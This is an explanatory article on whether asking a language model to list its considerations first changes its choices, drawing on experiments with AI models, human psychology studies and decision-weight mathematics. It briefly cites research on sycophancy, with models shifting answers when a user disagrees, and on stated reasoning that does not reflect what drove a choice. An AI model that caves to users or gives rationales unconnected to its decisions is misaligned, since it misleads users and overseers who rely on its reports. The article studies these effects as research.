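# Does asking a language model to list its considerations first change the choice it makes?

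## What it means for a list of considerations to change a choice

People use large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, to choose between options, such as which of two answers to a question is better. Researchers who want to explain those choices often ask the model to list what matters before it chooses, and they treat the list as a record of what drove the choice. But the model also reads the list when it chooses, so asking for it may lead to a different choice from the one the researchers set out to explain. Such a change, whether in the choice or in how much each consideration counts towards it, is called an elicitation effect.

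Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between two job offers. Offer A pays £52,000 a year, with a 55-minute commute and a one-year contract. Offer B pays £46,000, with a 20-minute commute and a permanent contract. Pay, commute and security are attributes, which are features that differ between the options and may count for or against them. The researcher can present this choice in four ways.

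- In the choice-only condition, the model replies with a letter and nothing else.
- In the list-first condition, it writes its considerations and then gives the letter.
- In the answer-first condition, it gives the letter and then writes its considerations.
- In the separate-report condition, it chooses in one conversation. In another, which holds no trace of the first, it reports how heavily it weighs pay, commute and security.

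The text in which a model states its considerations is a rationale, wherever it stands relative to the answer.

Real prompts look much like this. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) presents one version of a two-option choice with the instruction "Reply with only the letter of your choice" and another with "Think through your decision step by step". The second instruction requests a chain of thought (step-by-step text before the final answer), which is looser than a list. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) use a very short answer-first format in which the model names its option and then, on the same line, the single most important attribute. The clearest example of the separate-report condition is *Self-Interpretability*, in which Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) had models make thousands of choices, each in its own conversation. In further conversations,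 they showed the models new pairs of options and asked only for the weights, with no decision stated, so that the models could not infer their preferences from their own choices.

### What stands on the page when the model chooses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text in the conversation so far, then picks one and appends it. The model's own earlier words are part of that text. So in the list-first condition the chance of choosing A is an average over all the lists $L$ that the model might have written:

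$$P(A \mid \text{list-first}) = \sum_{L} P(L \mid \text{prompt})\; P(A \mid \text{prompt}, L)$$

In the choice-only condition there is no $L$, and the model chooses a letter directly after the prompt. The probability of choosing A need not be the same in the two conditions. If most of the lists focus on security, and such lists make A less probable, then the model chooses A less often when it writes a list first.

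A model can read its list of considerations without the list changing its choice. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. The model may write three sensible sentences and then give the answer it would have given anyway, which is usually called post-hoc reasoning.

Still, there is good evidence that earlier text can change later text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting ready-made reasoning into models' chains of thought reliably changed what they wrote next. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, tested something closer to ordinary use. Four models divided a probability between two patients competing for treatment, then answered again with one extra sentence about the patients' backgrounds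 or sex. The second question came either in the same conversation, after the first answer, or in a new conversation without it. The effect of the extra sentence differed significantly between these two conditions in 16 of 32 pairings of model and patient attribute. In 11 of those 16, the shift towards the second patient was larger when the conversation included the earlier answer, and in 5 it was larger without it. Four of those 5 came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so it seems hard to predict in which direction earlier text will change an answer.

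Who wrote the earlier text can also affect the choice. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model tended to stick with its own earlier answer when it could see it. The tendency almost disappeared when the prompt attributed the same answer to a different model. A list the model wrote itself may therefore affect its choice differently from one a researcher supplies, which is a reason for some care with experiments on inserted reasoning. Neither this experiment nor that of Gibson and colleagues used lists of considerations, so they establish the mechanism but not the size of the effect for lists.

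In the answer-first condition, the model writes its rationale after the letter, so the rationale cannot change that letter. The *instruction* to explain can still affect the choice, because a model that has read "choose, then explain your choice" might lean towards whichever offer is easier to defend. A researcher can avoid this by requesting the explanation in a second message, after the model has returned its letter. If the conversation goes on to a second pair of jobs, the explanation of the first choice comes before the second choice and can influence it.

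### A faithful list and an unchanged choice

People often confuse two questions: whether the list is faithful to the choice that follows it, and whether the model would have made the same choice without being asked for a list first. Lanham and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, under which stated reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

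Suppose that in the choice-only condition the model picks job offer A, which pays more, 70% of the time. In the list-first condition, it writes that a permanent contract is worth more than an extra £6,000 a year, and picks B. Suppose also that the list is perfectly faithful, so that job security did decide the choice and swapping the two contracts would reverse it. The researcher wanted to know why the model tends to prefer A when it doesn't write a list, but has only learned why it picked B when it did.

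A list can also be unfaithful and leave the choice unchanged. For example, a model might write a list entirely about security, choose without using it, and pick A exactly as often as before.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tests whether a model's stated reasons are faithful to its decision. When a model rejects a candidate and names a fact missing from the candidate's profile, the experimenter adds the fact and asks again. As controls, the experimenter also asks again with the profile unchanged and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length added. If the named fact changes the choice and the irrelevant sentence doesn't, the stated reason has some connection to the decision. This doesn't show whether the model would have picked the same candidate if it hadn't been asked for an explanation, which requires a condition where the model is asked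 only to choose.

The figures of Lanham and colleagues show the two coming apart in practice. Their model, a 175-billion-parameter assistant of 2023, got 28% of a set of algebra word problems right when it answered directly and 43% when it reasoned first, the largest gain of their eight tasks. So at least 15 answers in every hundred changed. This was also the task on which tampering with the reasoning altered the final answer most often, which by their tests makes it the *least* post-hoc reasoning of the eight. The reasoning with the best claim to be faithful went with the biggest change in answers. (The change need not be for the better. On a text-completion task accuracy fell from 71% to 66%.)

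A changed choice is distorted only relative to some other condition that somebody cares about. If a careers service always has the model list its considerations before it recommends a job, the list-first choice is the only one the model makes there, and a faithful list explains it properly. In algebra, the change is welcome. The change becomes a problem when a researcher studies a model in the list-first condition and draws conclusions about a model that other people run choice-only, or vice versa.

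The separate-report condition avoids that problem because its choices come from choice-only conversations. But the report no longer accompanies any particular decision. It is a claim about what the model does in other conversations, so it needs to be checked against the choices the model makes there.

### Decision weights

Checking a claim of that sort takes a number for how much security counts. A decision weight is how strongly a difference on one attribute moves the model's choice, and the standard way to estimate it is to collect many choices and fit a logistic model. Write $P$ for the probability of choosing A. The odds of A are $P/(1-P)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, which is zero when A and B are equally likely. The model is then

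$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = c + \sum_{k} w_k\,(a_k - b_k)$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the values of attribute $k$ for the two options, $w_k$ is its decision weight, and $c$ is a constant.

In the job-offer example, we can use invented weights of 0.5 for each extra £1,000 of pay, −0.3 for each extra ten minutes of commute, and 1.1 for a permanent contract. Offer A pays £6,000 more, which adds 3.0 to the log-odds of choosing it. Its commute is 35 minutes longer, which subtracts 1.05, and it lacks the permanent contract, which subtracts 1.1. With a constant of zero, the log-odds are 0.85, so the model picks A 70% of the time. If the list doubles the weight on a permanent contract to 2.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged, the log-odds drop to −0.25 and the model picks A 44% of the time.

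One choice isn't enough to estimate three weights, so the experiments are large. Freedman and Toni used options with four attributes, each low, medium or high, and collected 4,800 choices for every model and subject area. They also showed each pair in both orders. The constant $c$ measures any tendency to choose the option labelled A, and swapping the order keeps that tendency from being mistaken for a preference about safety or price.

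*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), which concerns language models in immigration decisions, gets the same formula using an approach familiar from economics. Each option has a utility, which is the weighted sum of its attributes plus a random error, and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility. With two options and the usual assumption about the error, the log-odds equal the difference between the two weighted sums. Under this approach, weights can be measured only relative to the size of the error, so a language model whose choices merely become less erratic will show larger weights on every attribute, even if security has become no more important relative to the others.

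Comparing weights is more informative than counting changed choices, because the count depends heavily on which questions the researcher asks. If offer A paid £20,000 more than B instead of £6,000, the same doubling of the weight on security would leave A's share above 99% in both conditions, and the researcher would see little or no change. Choices change more easily when the options are nearly balanced. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports this pattern in how models respond when a user disagrees with them. The effect of a mildly worded opposing opinion on how often the model changed its answer was about 40 percentage points larger near the model's own boundary between two answers than on items where the model was certain.

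### Choices that change for no reason

A model normally draws its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can yield A once and B the next time. Suppose the model picks A 70% of the time in the choice-only condition and also 70% of the time in the list-first condition. The list has no effect whatever on A's share. Yet if the researcher asks once each way, the two answers disagree with probability

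$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

Across a hundred such questions, about 42 choices would appear to have changed. A count of flips therefore means little unless it is compared with the flip rate between repeated runs of the same condition.

A model's choice can still change between identical runs at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge which of two fixed answers was better on 500 prompts, twice with an identical setup at temperature zero. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point, so the average did not show how many outcomes had changed.

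The noise can also differ between conditions. In Yorke's data, the setups that reasoned before the verdict disagreed with their own reruns on 17.7% to 21.2% of prompts, while those that returned only a verdict label did so on 2.0% to 7.0%. To correct for this, Yorke subtracts the average of the two setups' rates from the share of outcomes that changed between them. Switching from the default, which reasons first, to the label alone changed 41.6% of outcomes. The two setups' own rates were 21.2% and 5.6%, so the excess was 28.2 points, which is far too large to be noise. However, the label-only setup also dropped instructions to write a reference answer and check for errors, so the excess can't all be attributed to the missing reasoning.

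For a choice between two options, if A's share is $p$ in one condition and $q$ in the other, the excess is the flip rate between conditions minus the average of the two within-condition rates, which equals $(p-q)^2$. If the list raises A's share from 70% to 90%, the flip rate between conditions is 34%, which is lower than the 42% between repeated runs of the choice-only condition. The excess is only 4 percentage points, even though A's share rose by 20. Where the budget allows, it is better to ask many times in each condition and compare the shares directly.

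Many experiments ask each question only once per condition. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as American residents with a given party and housing situation and say whether they would support affordable housing near their homes. The models answered each set of questions once with only a choice, once with a brief explanation after the choice, and once with the explanation before it. The table shows the share of answers that differed from the choice-only run, out of 360 comparisons per cell.

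| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

This design has no second choice-only run, but the middle column can serve as a reasonable substitute. An explanation that follows a choice can't have changed it, so the differences in that column must come from noise, from the instruction to explain, or from text left over from earlier questions. For Qwen and Gemma these differences are tiny, and the right-hand column looks like a real elicitation effect. For Phi, most of the apparent effect is already present when the explanation comes after the choice, so the 29.7% would be badly misleading on its own. Cai and colleagues warn against reading such explanations as passive records, because an explanation can be coherent and fit its answer even when it is part of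 a procedure that changed the answer.

### Models that deliberate unasked

Everything so far assumes that a model told to give only a letter writes no reasoning first. A reasoning model may not fit this assumption, because its developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the user requests one. An instruction to reply with a single letter restricts only the final reply, so the model may well go through pay, commute and security in the choice-only condition too, in text the researcher may never see. In that case, the experiment compares deliberation alone with deliberation plus a list.

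Researchers can sometimes switch a model's deliberation off. Freedman and Toni ran each of their four model families in a thinking and a non-thinking setting, but the way they switched between the two varied. They changed a reasoning-effort setting for the two GPT-5 models, changed the mode for Qwen3, and used a separately trained version of the model for Ministral. They caution that "thinking" and "non-thinking" describe how the settings behave in practice, not a common mechanism.

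Unrequested deliberation would also help explain a result that Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) report in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They had 20 models choose between gambles, with and without a request for an explanation. The request shifted the choices of ordinary conversational models, but more than half of the reasoning models barely changed theirs. Those reasoning models may have steadier preferences, or they may have already been writing out their considerations when no explanation was requested.

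## People asked for reasons before choosing, and models given the same tasks

Before similar research on language models, psychologists found that asking people for their reasons before they chose could change their choices too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. People without that access can still give reasons, but they have to draw them from elsewhere, such as general ideas about why people like things. If they then decide based on those reasons, they may choose differently than they would have if nobody had asked.

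### Strawberry jam and college courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this with 49 college students and five strawberry jams that taste experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th. After tasting, one group wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's video guide to running the experiment, the control group writes about why they chose their college major, so both groups write out reasons and only the subject differs. The experimenter says the sheet is just for organising one's thoughts, and throws it away. A second experimenter, who doesn't know which group a student is in, then hands out the rating forms, and the students put these anonymously into a covered box, so that nobody feels obliged to give ratings that match reasons someone else has read.

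The researchers correlated each student's ratings of the five jams with the experts' ranking. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel report an average correlation of nearly 0.6 in the control group and below 0.2 in the group that gave reasons, which was not significantly different from zero. The gap is large, but the study was small, with only five jams per correlation and about 25 of the 49 students in each group.

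In a second, larger experiment, Wilson and Schooler gave 243 students detailed information about nine psychology courses. A control group only read the information, another group wrote down reasons for and against taking the courses, and a third rated whether each piece of information made them more or less likely to enrol. Wilson and Schooler report that both kinds of introspection led to choices further from expert opinion, which came from students who had already taken the courses. However, according to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a reader's summary of the paper, the group that wrote reasons didn't differ significantly from the control group in which courses they preferred, but was less likely to register for the highly rated ones. Rating every piece of information had the stronger effect.

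Prompts for language models come in both forms. "List the considerations that matter" resembles writing down reasons, while "score each option on price, delay and safety, then choose" is closer to rating every piece of information. The course study gives some reason to expect the two prompts to have different effects.

### What should happen to the decision weights

Wilson and Schooler explain the two effects differently. When people analyse their reasons, they think of criteria that are plausible and easy to put into words, and base their choice on them even if those criteria had little to do with the original preference. A student can easily write that a jam is lumpy, but may struggle to say what makes it taste good. When people rate many attributes, they make more moderate judgements and distinguish less between the options.

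Both explanations make predictions about decision weights. Take an attribute $k$ that is easy to verbalise and an attribute $j$ that is not, and suppose both have positive weights. If easily verbalised attributes gain weight, then

$$\frac{w_k^{\text{list-first}}}{w_j^{\text{list-first}}} > \frac{w_k^{\text{choice-only}}}{w_j^{\text{choice-only}}}$$

Changes in how erratic the chooser is don't affect the ratios between weights. In the simplest case, more moderate judgements would also leave the ratios unchanged, because they would shrink all the weights by the same proportion. In the job-offer example, halving every weight lowers the share choosing the better-paid offer A from 70% to 60%, but the relative importance of pay, commute and security stays the same.

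In *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments* (1996), Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone estimated such weights in people. Their participants rated how much they liked 64 cartoon faces with six two-valued features, such as a straight or crooked nose. In a second study, they rated 60 yearbook photographs that varied along six dimensions. Half the participants thought about their reasons before each rating. Levine and colleagues regressed the ratings on the features to estimate each person's weights. Thinking about reasons made the weighting more variable and less consistent.

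Scattered weights suggest that different reasons come to mind on different occasions, and that each has some influence when it does. This does not quite fit the hypothesis, because if the same few easily verbalised features came to everyone's mind every time, their weights should rise consistently. For a language model that writes a new list in every run, scattered weights seem at least as plausible as a consistent shift.

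It would also be harder to detect. Suppose the model ignores job security in half of its lists, giving a permanent contract a weight of 0, and gives it a weight of 2.2 in the other half. The average weight is still 1.1, as in the choice-only condition. The model picks offer A 88% of the time when the weight is 0 and 44% of the time when it is 2.2, or 66% overall. A researcher who compared only that 66% with the original 70% would conclude that the lists barely matter, even though each list has a large effect on the choice that follows it.

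Millar and Tesser (1986) made a more specific proposal about which attitudes should shift. They distinguished the cognitive component of an attitude, what a person believes about a thing, from the affective component, how the person feels about it. According to Scarabis, Florack and Gosejohann (2006), Millar and Tesser argued that thinking about reasons makes the cognitive component more salient, so the resulting attitude should predict behaviour driven by beliefs but not behaviour driven by feelings. In their experiment, what people did as a means to an end correlated with the cognitive component. *The effects of prior experience and thought on the attitude-behavior relationship* (Millar and Millar, 1998) describes the proposal as also covering the reverse case, in which focusing on feelings can make the affective component more important.

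In 1989 Millar and Tesser found that thinking beforehand weakened the link between attitude and behaviour only when a person's beliefs and feelings about something conflicted. By the same logic, if the attributes in a model's list favour the same option as everything else that influences the choice, listing them can change the weight given to each attribute a good deal without changing the choice. An experiment that looks for elicitation effects therefore needs pairs of options where the listed attributes favour one option and the other influences favour the other.

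### Thinking aloud and explaining

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that whether verbalising disturbs a person's thinking depends on what they are asked to say. On their account, thinking aloud doesn't change the course of thought, because the person is only putting into words what is already in short-term memory. But asking people to explain, or to describe particular kinds of information, can change how well they do the task, because it makes them produce information they wouldn't otherwise have produced.

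Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the account in a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, comparing people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. The effect of thinking aloud on performance was $r = -0.03$, on a scale from −1 to 1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Explaining, however, significantly improved performance compared with silence. Both kinds of speaking tended to make people slower.

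A required list of attributes resembles explaining, because the instruction specifies what kind of information to produce and the chooser might not have produced it unasked. So Ericsson and Simon's defence of thinking aloud doesn't cover the list-first condition, and their theory predicts that the list will make a difference.

Sieck describes a mechanism that could account for both the average benefit of explaining and the result of the jam study. Explaining makes the relevant aspects of a situation more active in a person's mind, so they get more weight in what the person does. This helps when the aspects that people can explain are the ones that matter, but it would do harm in a task like jam tasting if the aspects that matter are hard to describe.

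Thinking aloud has no real counterpart in a conversational model that answers directly, because such a model has no running commentary to observe. Even a vague "think step by step" makes it write text it would not otherwise have written. The nearest equivalent is a reasoning model that deliberates whether or not anyone asks. A researcher can read that chain of thought without adding to it, but requesting a list as well does add something.

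### Six of the human tasks, given to models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, applied this literature to language models. They chose six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate or explain, built much larger versions, and compared models' direct answers with their answers after a chain of thought. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model they ran on all six tasks. On the vehicle task, a higher number is worse.

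| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought first |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, accuracy | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Face recognition, accuracy | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Vehicles with exceptions, passes needed | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Logical inconsistency, accuracy on the largest dataset | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Tilted cups, accuracy | 38% | 40% |
| Best apartment, accuracy when options are close | 47% | 45% |
| Best apartment, accuracy when options are far apart | 80% | 87% |

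In the grammar task, the model is given 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, and must judge whether a new string follows them too. Half the new strings do, and the rest are valid strings with one letter replaced. Chain of thought lowered accuracy by between 1.8 and 23.1 percentage points in seven of the eight models that Liu and colleagues could run with and without it. They also report a drop of 36.3 points, from GPT-4o's 94.0% when answering directly to 57.7% on the same 440 problems for OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points is a safer measure of the effect because it doesn't compare two different models.

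In the face task, the model is given a photograph and has to find the same person among five candidates who all fit the same verbal description. All six models did worse with chain of thought, though the drop was not significant for one of them. This closely resembles the finding that describing a face in words makes people worse at recognising it.

The vehicle task is the most informative about weights. The model learns labels for ten vehicles by guessing, getting feedback and going through the list again, up to 15 times. One feature matches the correct label for 80% of the vehicles, three are irrelevant, and the licence plate uniquely identifies each vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it labelled every vehicle correctly by the second or third pass. With chain of thought, it still averaged eight out of ten after 15 passes, the same number the 80% rule gets right. Liu and colleagues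 think the reasoning probably led the model to rely on that rule and neglect the earlier feedback, which contained all the answers. When they explicitly told the model to match licence plates, the disadvantage disappeared.

For models, the hypothesis may need rewording to say that the attributes which gain weight are those that sound like good reasons, rather than those that are easy to put into words. A licence plate is very easy to put into words, but it makes a poor explanation, because "this plate was in group A last time" sounds like looking up the answer rather than giving a reason such as "vehicles with this feature belong in group A".

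The other three tasks did not reproduce the human pattern. When people explain how two inconsistent statements could both be true, they become worse at noticing the inconsistency. GPT-4o became much better at it, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly became somewhat worse. Liu and colleagues got very similar results whether they asked the models to reason in general or to explain the inconsistency, so Ericsson and Simon's distinction between thinking aloud and explaining made little difference here. In the tilted-cup task, where the model judges how much water would reach the rim at a given angle, chain of thought made no significant difference to any model.

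Liu and colleagues also tested whether human failures help predict where chain of thought does harm. They compared their 50 differences between conditions with 100,000 random samples of 50 from an earlier collection of 378 such differences, and none of the samples had a larger average drop. But the 50 differences come from only six tasks, and results within a task tend to be alike, so the test overstates the strength of the evidence.

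### Choosing an apartment

The apartment task is the closest of the six to the job-offer example. In the original human experiment, participants saw each of 48 statements about four apartments for four seconds, then picked the best apartment. Those who did a distracting task before picking chose better than those who deliberated. Liu and colleagues described each of four apartments on 80 features, for a total of 320 statements, and the model could still see all of them when it chose.

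Chain of thought mostly helped models choose the best apartment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 50% to 62% when the best apartment was only slightly better than the next, and from 81% to 95% when the gap was wide. Claude 3 Opus also improved, but barely at the middle level of difficulty. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest sets, largely because it often returned no answer after deliberating, so we can infer little about its preferences from the drop.

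The interpretation depends heavily on how the best apartment was defined. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each statement from −5 to 5 for its effect on an average tenant's impression, and the correct choice was the apartment with the highest average rating. The answer key is therefore made of stated ratings, with no further weighting of the features. Liu and colleagues observe that the chains of thought turned the task into adding up how important the features were. A model that adds up stated importance will naturally get closer to an answer key made the same way. If the same model, answering directly, consistently gave noise more weight than the ratings imply, its choices would count as errors. The choices improved by Liu and colleagues' standard, but the improvement could equally be a change in how the model weighted the features.

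### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024, and nobody appears to have rerun the six tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. Related work suggests that the general pattern still holds. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, finds that extended thinking helps on questions about what a speaker really means but hurts on some others, including simple physics questions where the model's first answer is sometimes right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. It also reports that models may ignore an instruction to answer directly, which would make it hard to set up a clean choice-only condition. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable.

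A link between long reasoning and wrong answers doesn't show that the length caused the errors, since harder questions may produce both. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) has better evidence, from questions about what other people believe or intend. Limiting the number of tokens a reasoning model could use for thinking reduced the problem. The models also often started from the answer options and looked for a justification for one of them. They did better when they had to reason first and match their conclusion to the options afterwards. A model that lists considerations after seeing two job offers could also work backwards, in which case its leaning towards one offer would produce the list rather than result from it.

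### How much of the human mechanism carries over

Limited memory in people has no simple equivalent in models. The people choosing apartments had to remember 48 statements that they could no longer see, and deliberation probably made them rely on the few they remembered. A model can still read all 320 statements when it answers. It is limited by how much it can compute before it produces the first token of an answer, and writing things out relaxes that limit because it can use each intermediate result in the next step. Liu and colleagues accept that their set-up may have removed the human weakness, and suggest that a model that had to retrieve the statements from a separate memory might show it again.

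Feelings that are hard to put into words are a more difficult case. A model has not tasted the jam, but it can have information that it uses well in a direct answer and badly in an explanation. The grammar and face results are hard to explain otherwise. Considerations that are easy to verbalise can therefore crowd out the rest, whether or not models have anything like feelings. How much this can happen depends on the task. When a model compares job offers, it receives pay, commute and contract type as words and numbers, so none of them is hard to verbalise. It is most likely to leave out influences such as the order of the offers or the tone of their descriptions, and making a list could well reduce those influences.

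Models probably have something like the human tendency to give reasons that merely sound right, because they learn to give reasons from text that people wrote. If people commonly cite job security when they explain such choices, a model is likely to cite it too, regardless of how much job security affected its choice when it answered directly.

How long the effect lasts differs between people and models. According to AcaWiki, the change of attitude in the jam study was mostly temporary, and the students no longer had their lists when they gave their ratings. A model's list stays word for word in the conversation and is absent from a new one, so its effect does not fade gradually. A researcher can remove the effect completely by starting a new conversation, which is impossible with a person who has already thought about their reasons.

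### A less accurate choice and a changed choice

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether asking for reasons moved people's or models' choices away from a standard, such as an expert ranking or an answer key. This doesn't measure how many choices changed. The grammar task has only two possible answers, so GPT-4o's fall in accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4% means that at least 23.1% of its answers changed. If it never got the same string wrong in both conditions, 48.1% changed. For the closest apartments, its accuracy went from 47% to 45%, so anywhere from 2% to all of its choices could have changed.

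A change in a choice doesn't by itself mean that the choice got worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) make this point about people, and say that thinking about reasons might make an attitude better informed and less impulsive. They still expect harm in many cases, because they assume that people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked for reasons. It is far from clear whether this assumption holds for a language model answering with a single letter. Researchers who cite this psychology have also studied models' choices between sooner and later rewards, which have no correct answer, so only whether the choices changed can be measured.

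## Choices between sooner and later money, and between gambles

A choice between a small sum soon and a larger sum later has no correct answer, because the best choice depends on how much the chooser minds waiting. Economists measure this with a discount rate. Someone with a yearly discount rate of 25% is indifferent between £100 now and £125 in a year, and a more patient person has a lower rate. If a model's discount rate changes when a researcher asks for its reasons first, the request has changed how much weight the model gives to delay.

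*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) provides the earliest clear case. Goli and Singh tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because it estimated a weight both with and without asking the models for reasons.

### 1,000 tokens in a month, or more later

The model had to imagine taking part in a survey and being paid in "tokens" (an invented currency, unrelated to the pieces of text that models generate). It chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger sum 1 to 36 months after that. Goli and Singh set the larger sum by applying a yearly interest rate of between 5% and 200%. Waiting a further year brought 1,050 tokens at the lowest rate and 3,000 at the highest. They combined nine delays with seven interest rates and presented each of the 63 combinations 10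 times in each of 22 languages, for 13,860 choices per condition. The sooner option came first in half of the questions.

In the choice-only condition, the instructions included "There is no need to explain your choice, simply answer with (1) or (2)." In the other condition, they ended with "Think step by step, and explain your decision", and GPT-4 typically wrote several reasons before it chose. In one example, GPT-4 had to choose between 1,000 tokens and 1,562 tokens two years later. It discussed how urgently it might need the tokens and what it could earn by investing them in the meantime.

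GPT-4 chose the later reward 16% of the time without an explanation and 34.5% of the time with one. At least 18.5% of its answers therefore changed, far more than sampling noise could explain with this many choices. The size of the change varied enough between languages to alter their ranking by patience.

The discount rates shift in the same way. Goli and Singh estimated them separately for languages with strong future-tense marking, such as English, and languages with weak marking, such as German, where a speaker can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow". Some earlier research had found that speakers of weak-marking languages are more patient. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the yearly rate, where 1 means 100%.

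| Languages | Choice only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak future-tense marking | 1.715–1.948 | 1.206–1.367 |
| Strong future-tense marking | 1.948–2.210 | 1.301–1.470 |

Asking for an explanation changed the rate more than the language of the question did. At the midpoint of each interval, the request lowered the rate by about 0.55 in the weak-marking languages and 0.69 in the others. The difference between the two groups of languages, which was part of what Goli and Singh set out to study, was only 0.25 without an explanation and 0.10 with one.

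GPT-4's choices were also closer to people's when it gave an explanation. People's discount rates were below 1 in all the human studies that Goli and Singh cite. Goli and Singh warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the people in those studies weren't asked to explain their choices, and being asked to explain can change people's choices too.

### A discount rate and a noise parameter

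Goli and Singh also report that GPT-4's choices responded more steeply to the interest rate when it explained itself. It could have become more patient, so that offers it used to reject were now attractive, or it could have followed the same preferences more consistently. Their choice model has separate parameters for patience and consistency, because only a change in patience is a change in relative decision weights.

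The model first converts each reward into its present value. A reward of $r$ tokens that arrives in $m$ months is worth

$$V = \frac{r}{(1+\delta)^{m/12}}$$

where $\delta$ is the yearly discount rate. The probability of choosing the later reward is then

$$P(\text{later}) = \frac{V_{\text{later}}^{1/\mu}}{V_{\text{later}}^{1/\mu} + V_{\text{sooner}}^{1/\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is the noise parameter. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the model always takes the option with the higher present value. As $\mu$ grows, its choices approach a coin toss.

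Taking logarithms turns this into the logistic model used earlier to define decision weights. If the later reward is $r_2$, the sooner reward is $r_1$ and $d$ months separate them, then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{later})}{P(\text{sooner})} = \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{r_2}{r_1} \;-\; \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{\mu}\cdot\frac{d}{12}$$

The weight on money is $1/\mu$ and the weight on a year of delay is $\ln(1+\delta)/\mu$. Dividing the second by the first cancels $\mu$ and leaves $\ln(1+\delta)$. The discount rate therefore measures how heavily delay counts relative to money, and it stays the same if choices only become steadier. For the weak-marking languages, $\ln(1+\delta)$ fell from about 1.04 to 0.83 when GPT-4 explained itself, so the weight on delay relative to money fell by about a fifth.

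Take the offer of 3,000 tokens a year after the 1,000. At a discount rate of 1.83, the middle of the choice-only interval, the later option is worth $3{,}000/2.83 = 1{,}060$ tokens at the time the 1,000 would arrive, or 1.06 times the sooner one. At 1.29, the middle of the interval with an explanation, it is worth 1.31 times the sooner one. Goli and Singh do not give their estimates of the noise parameter, but with an assumed value of 0.2 the model would choose the later option with probability

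$$\frac{1.06^5}{1 + 1.06^5} \approx 57\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1.31^5}{1+1.31^5} \approx 79\%$$

Steadier choices could produce exactly the same increase. If the discount rate stayed at 1.83 and the noise parameter fell from 0.2 to 0.044, the later option's share would also rise from 57% to 79%. A researcher who studied only this offer could not tell which of the two had happened. A less generous offer, such as 2,000 tokens a year later, separates them:

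| | 2,000 tokens a year later | 3,000 tokens a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 1.83, noise 0.2 | 15% | 57% |
| More patient: discount rate 1.29, noise 0.2 | 34% | 79% |
| Steadier: discount rate 1.83, noise 0.044 | under 0.1% | 79% |

A more patient model takes both the good and the poor offer more often, while a steadier model takes the good offer more often and almost never takes the poor one. Estimating both patience and steadiness therefore requires offers on both sides of the point where the model is indifferent, which the wide range of interest rates was meant to provide.

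The overall shares also count against steadiness as the whole explanation. In this model, the later reward has the higher present value only if the interest rate offered exceeds the discount rate. At a discount rate of 1.83, only the 200% offers meet that condition, so a perfectly steady chooser would take the later reward in one combination out of seven, or 14% of the time. GPT-4 started at 16%, so becoming steadier could not have raised its share to 34.5%. More erratic choices could have raised it, but they would also have narrowed the gap between its responses to the lowest and highest interest rates, whereas Goli and Singh report a steeper response. A change in the relative weight of delay is a much better explanation.

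However, the discounting model fits the shares only loosely. At a discount rate of 1.29, the 200% offers are still the only ones worth waiting for, so a share of 34.5% must include many choices that go against the fitted rate. Some of this mismatch comes from pooling languages, since the rate fell below 1 in a few of them. The rest is noise or a sign that one discount rate doesn't describe GPT-4's choices well. The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

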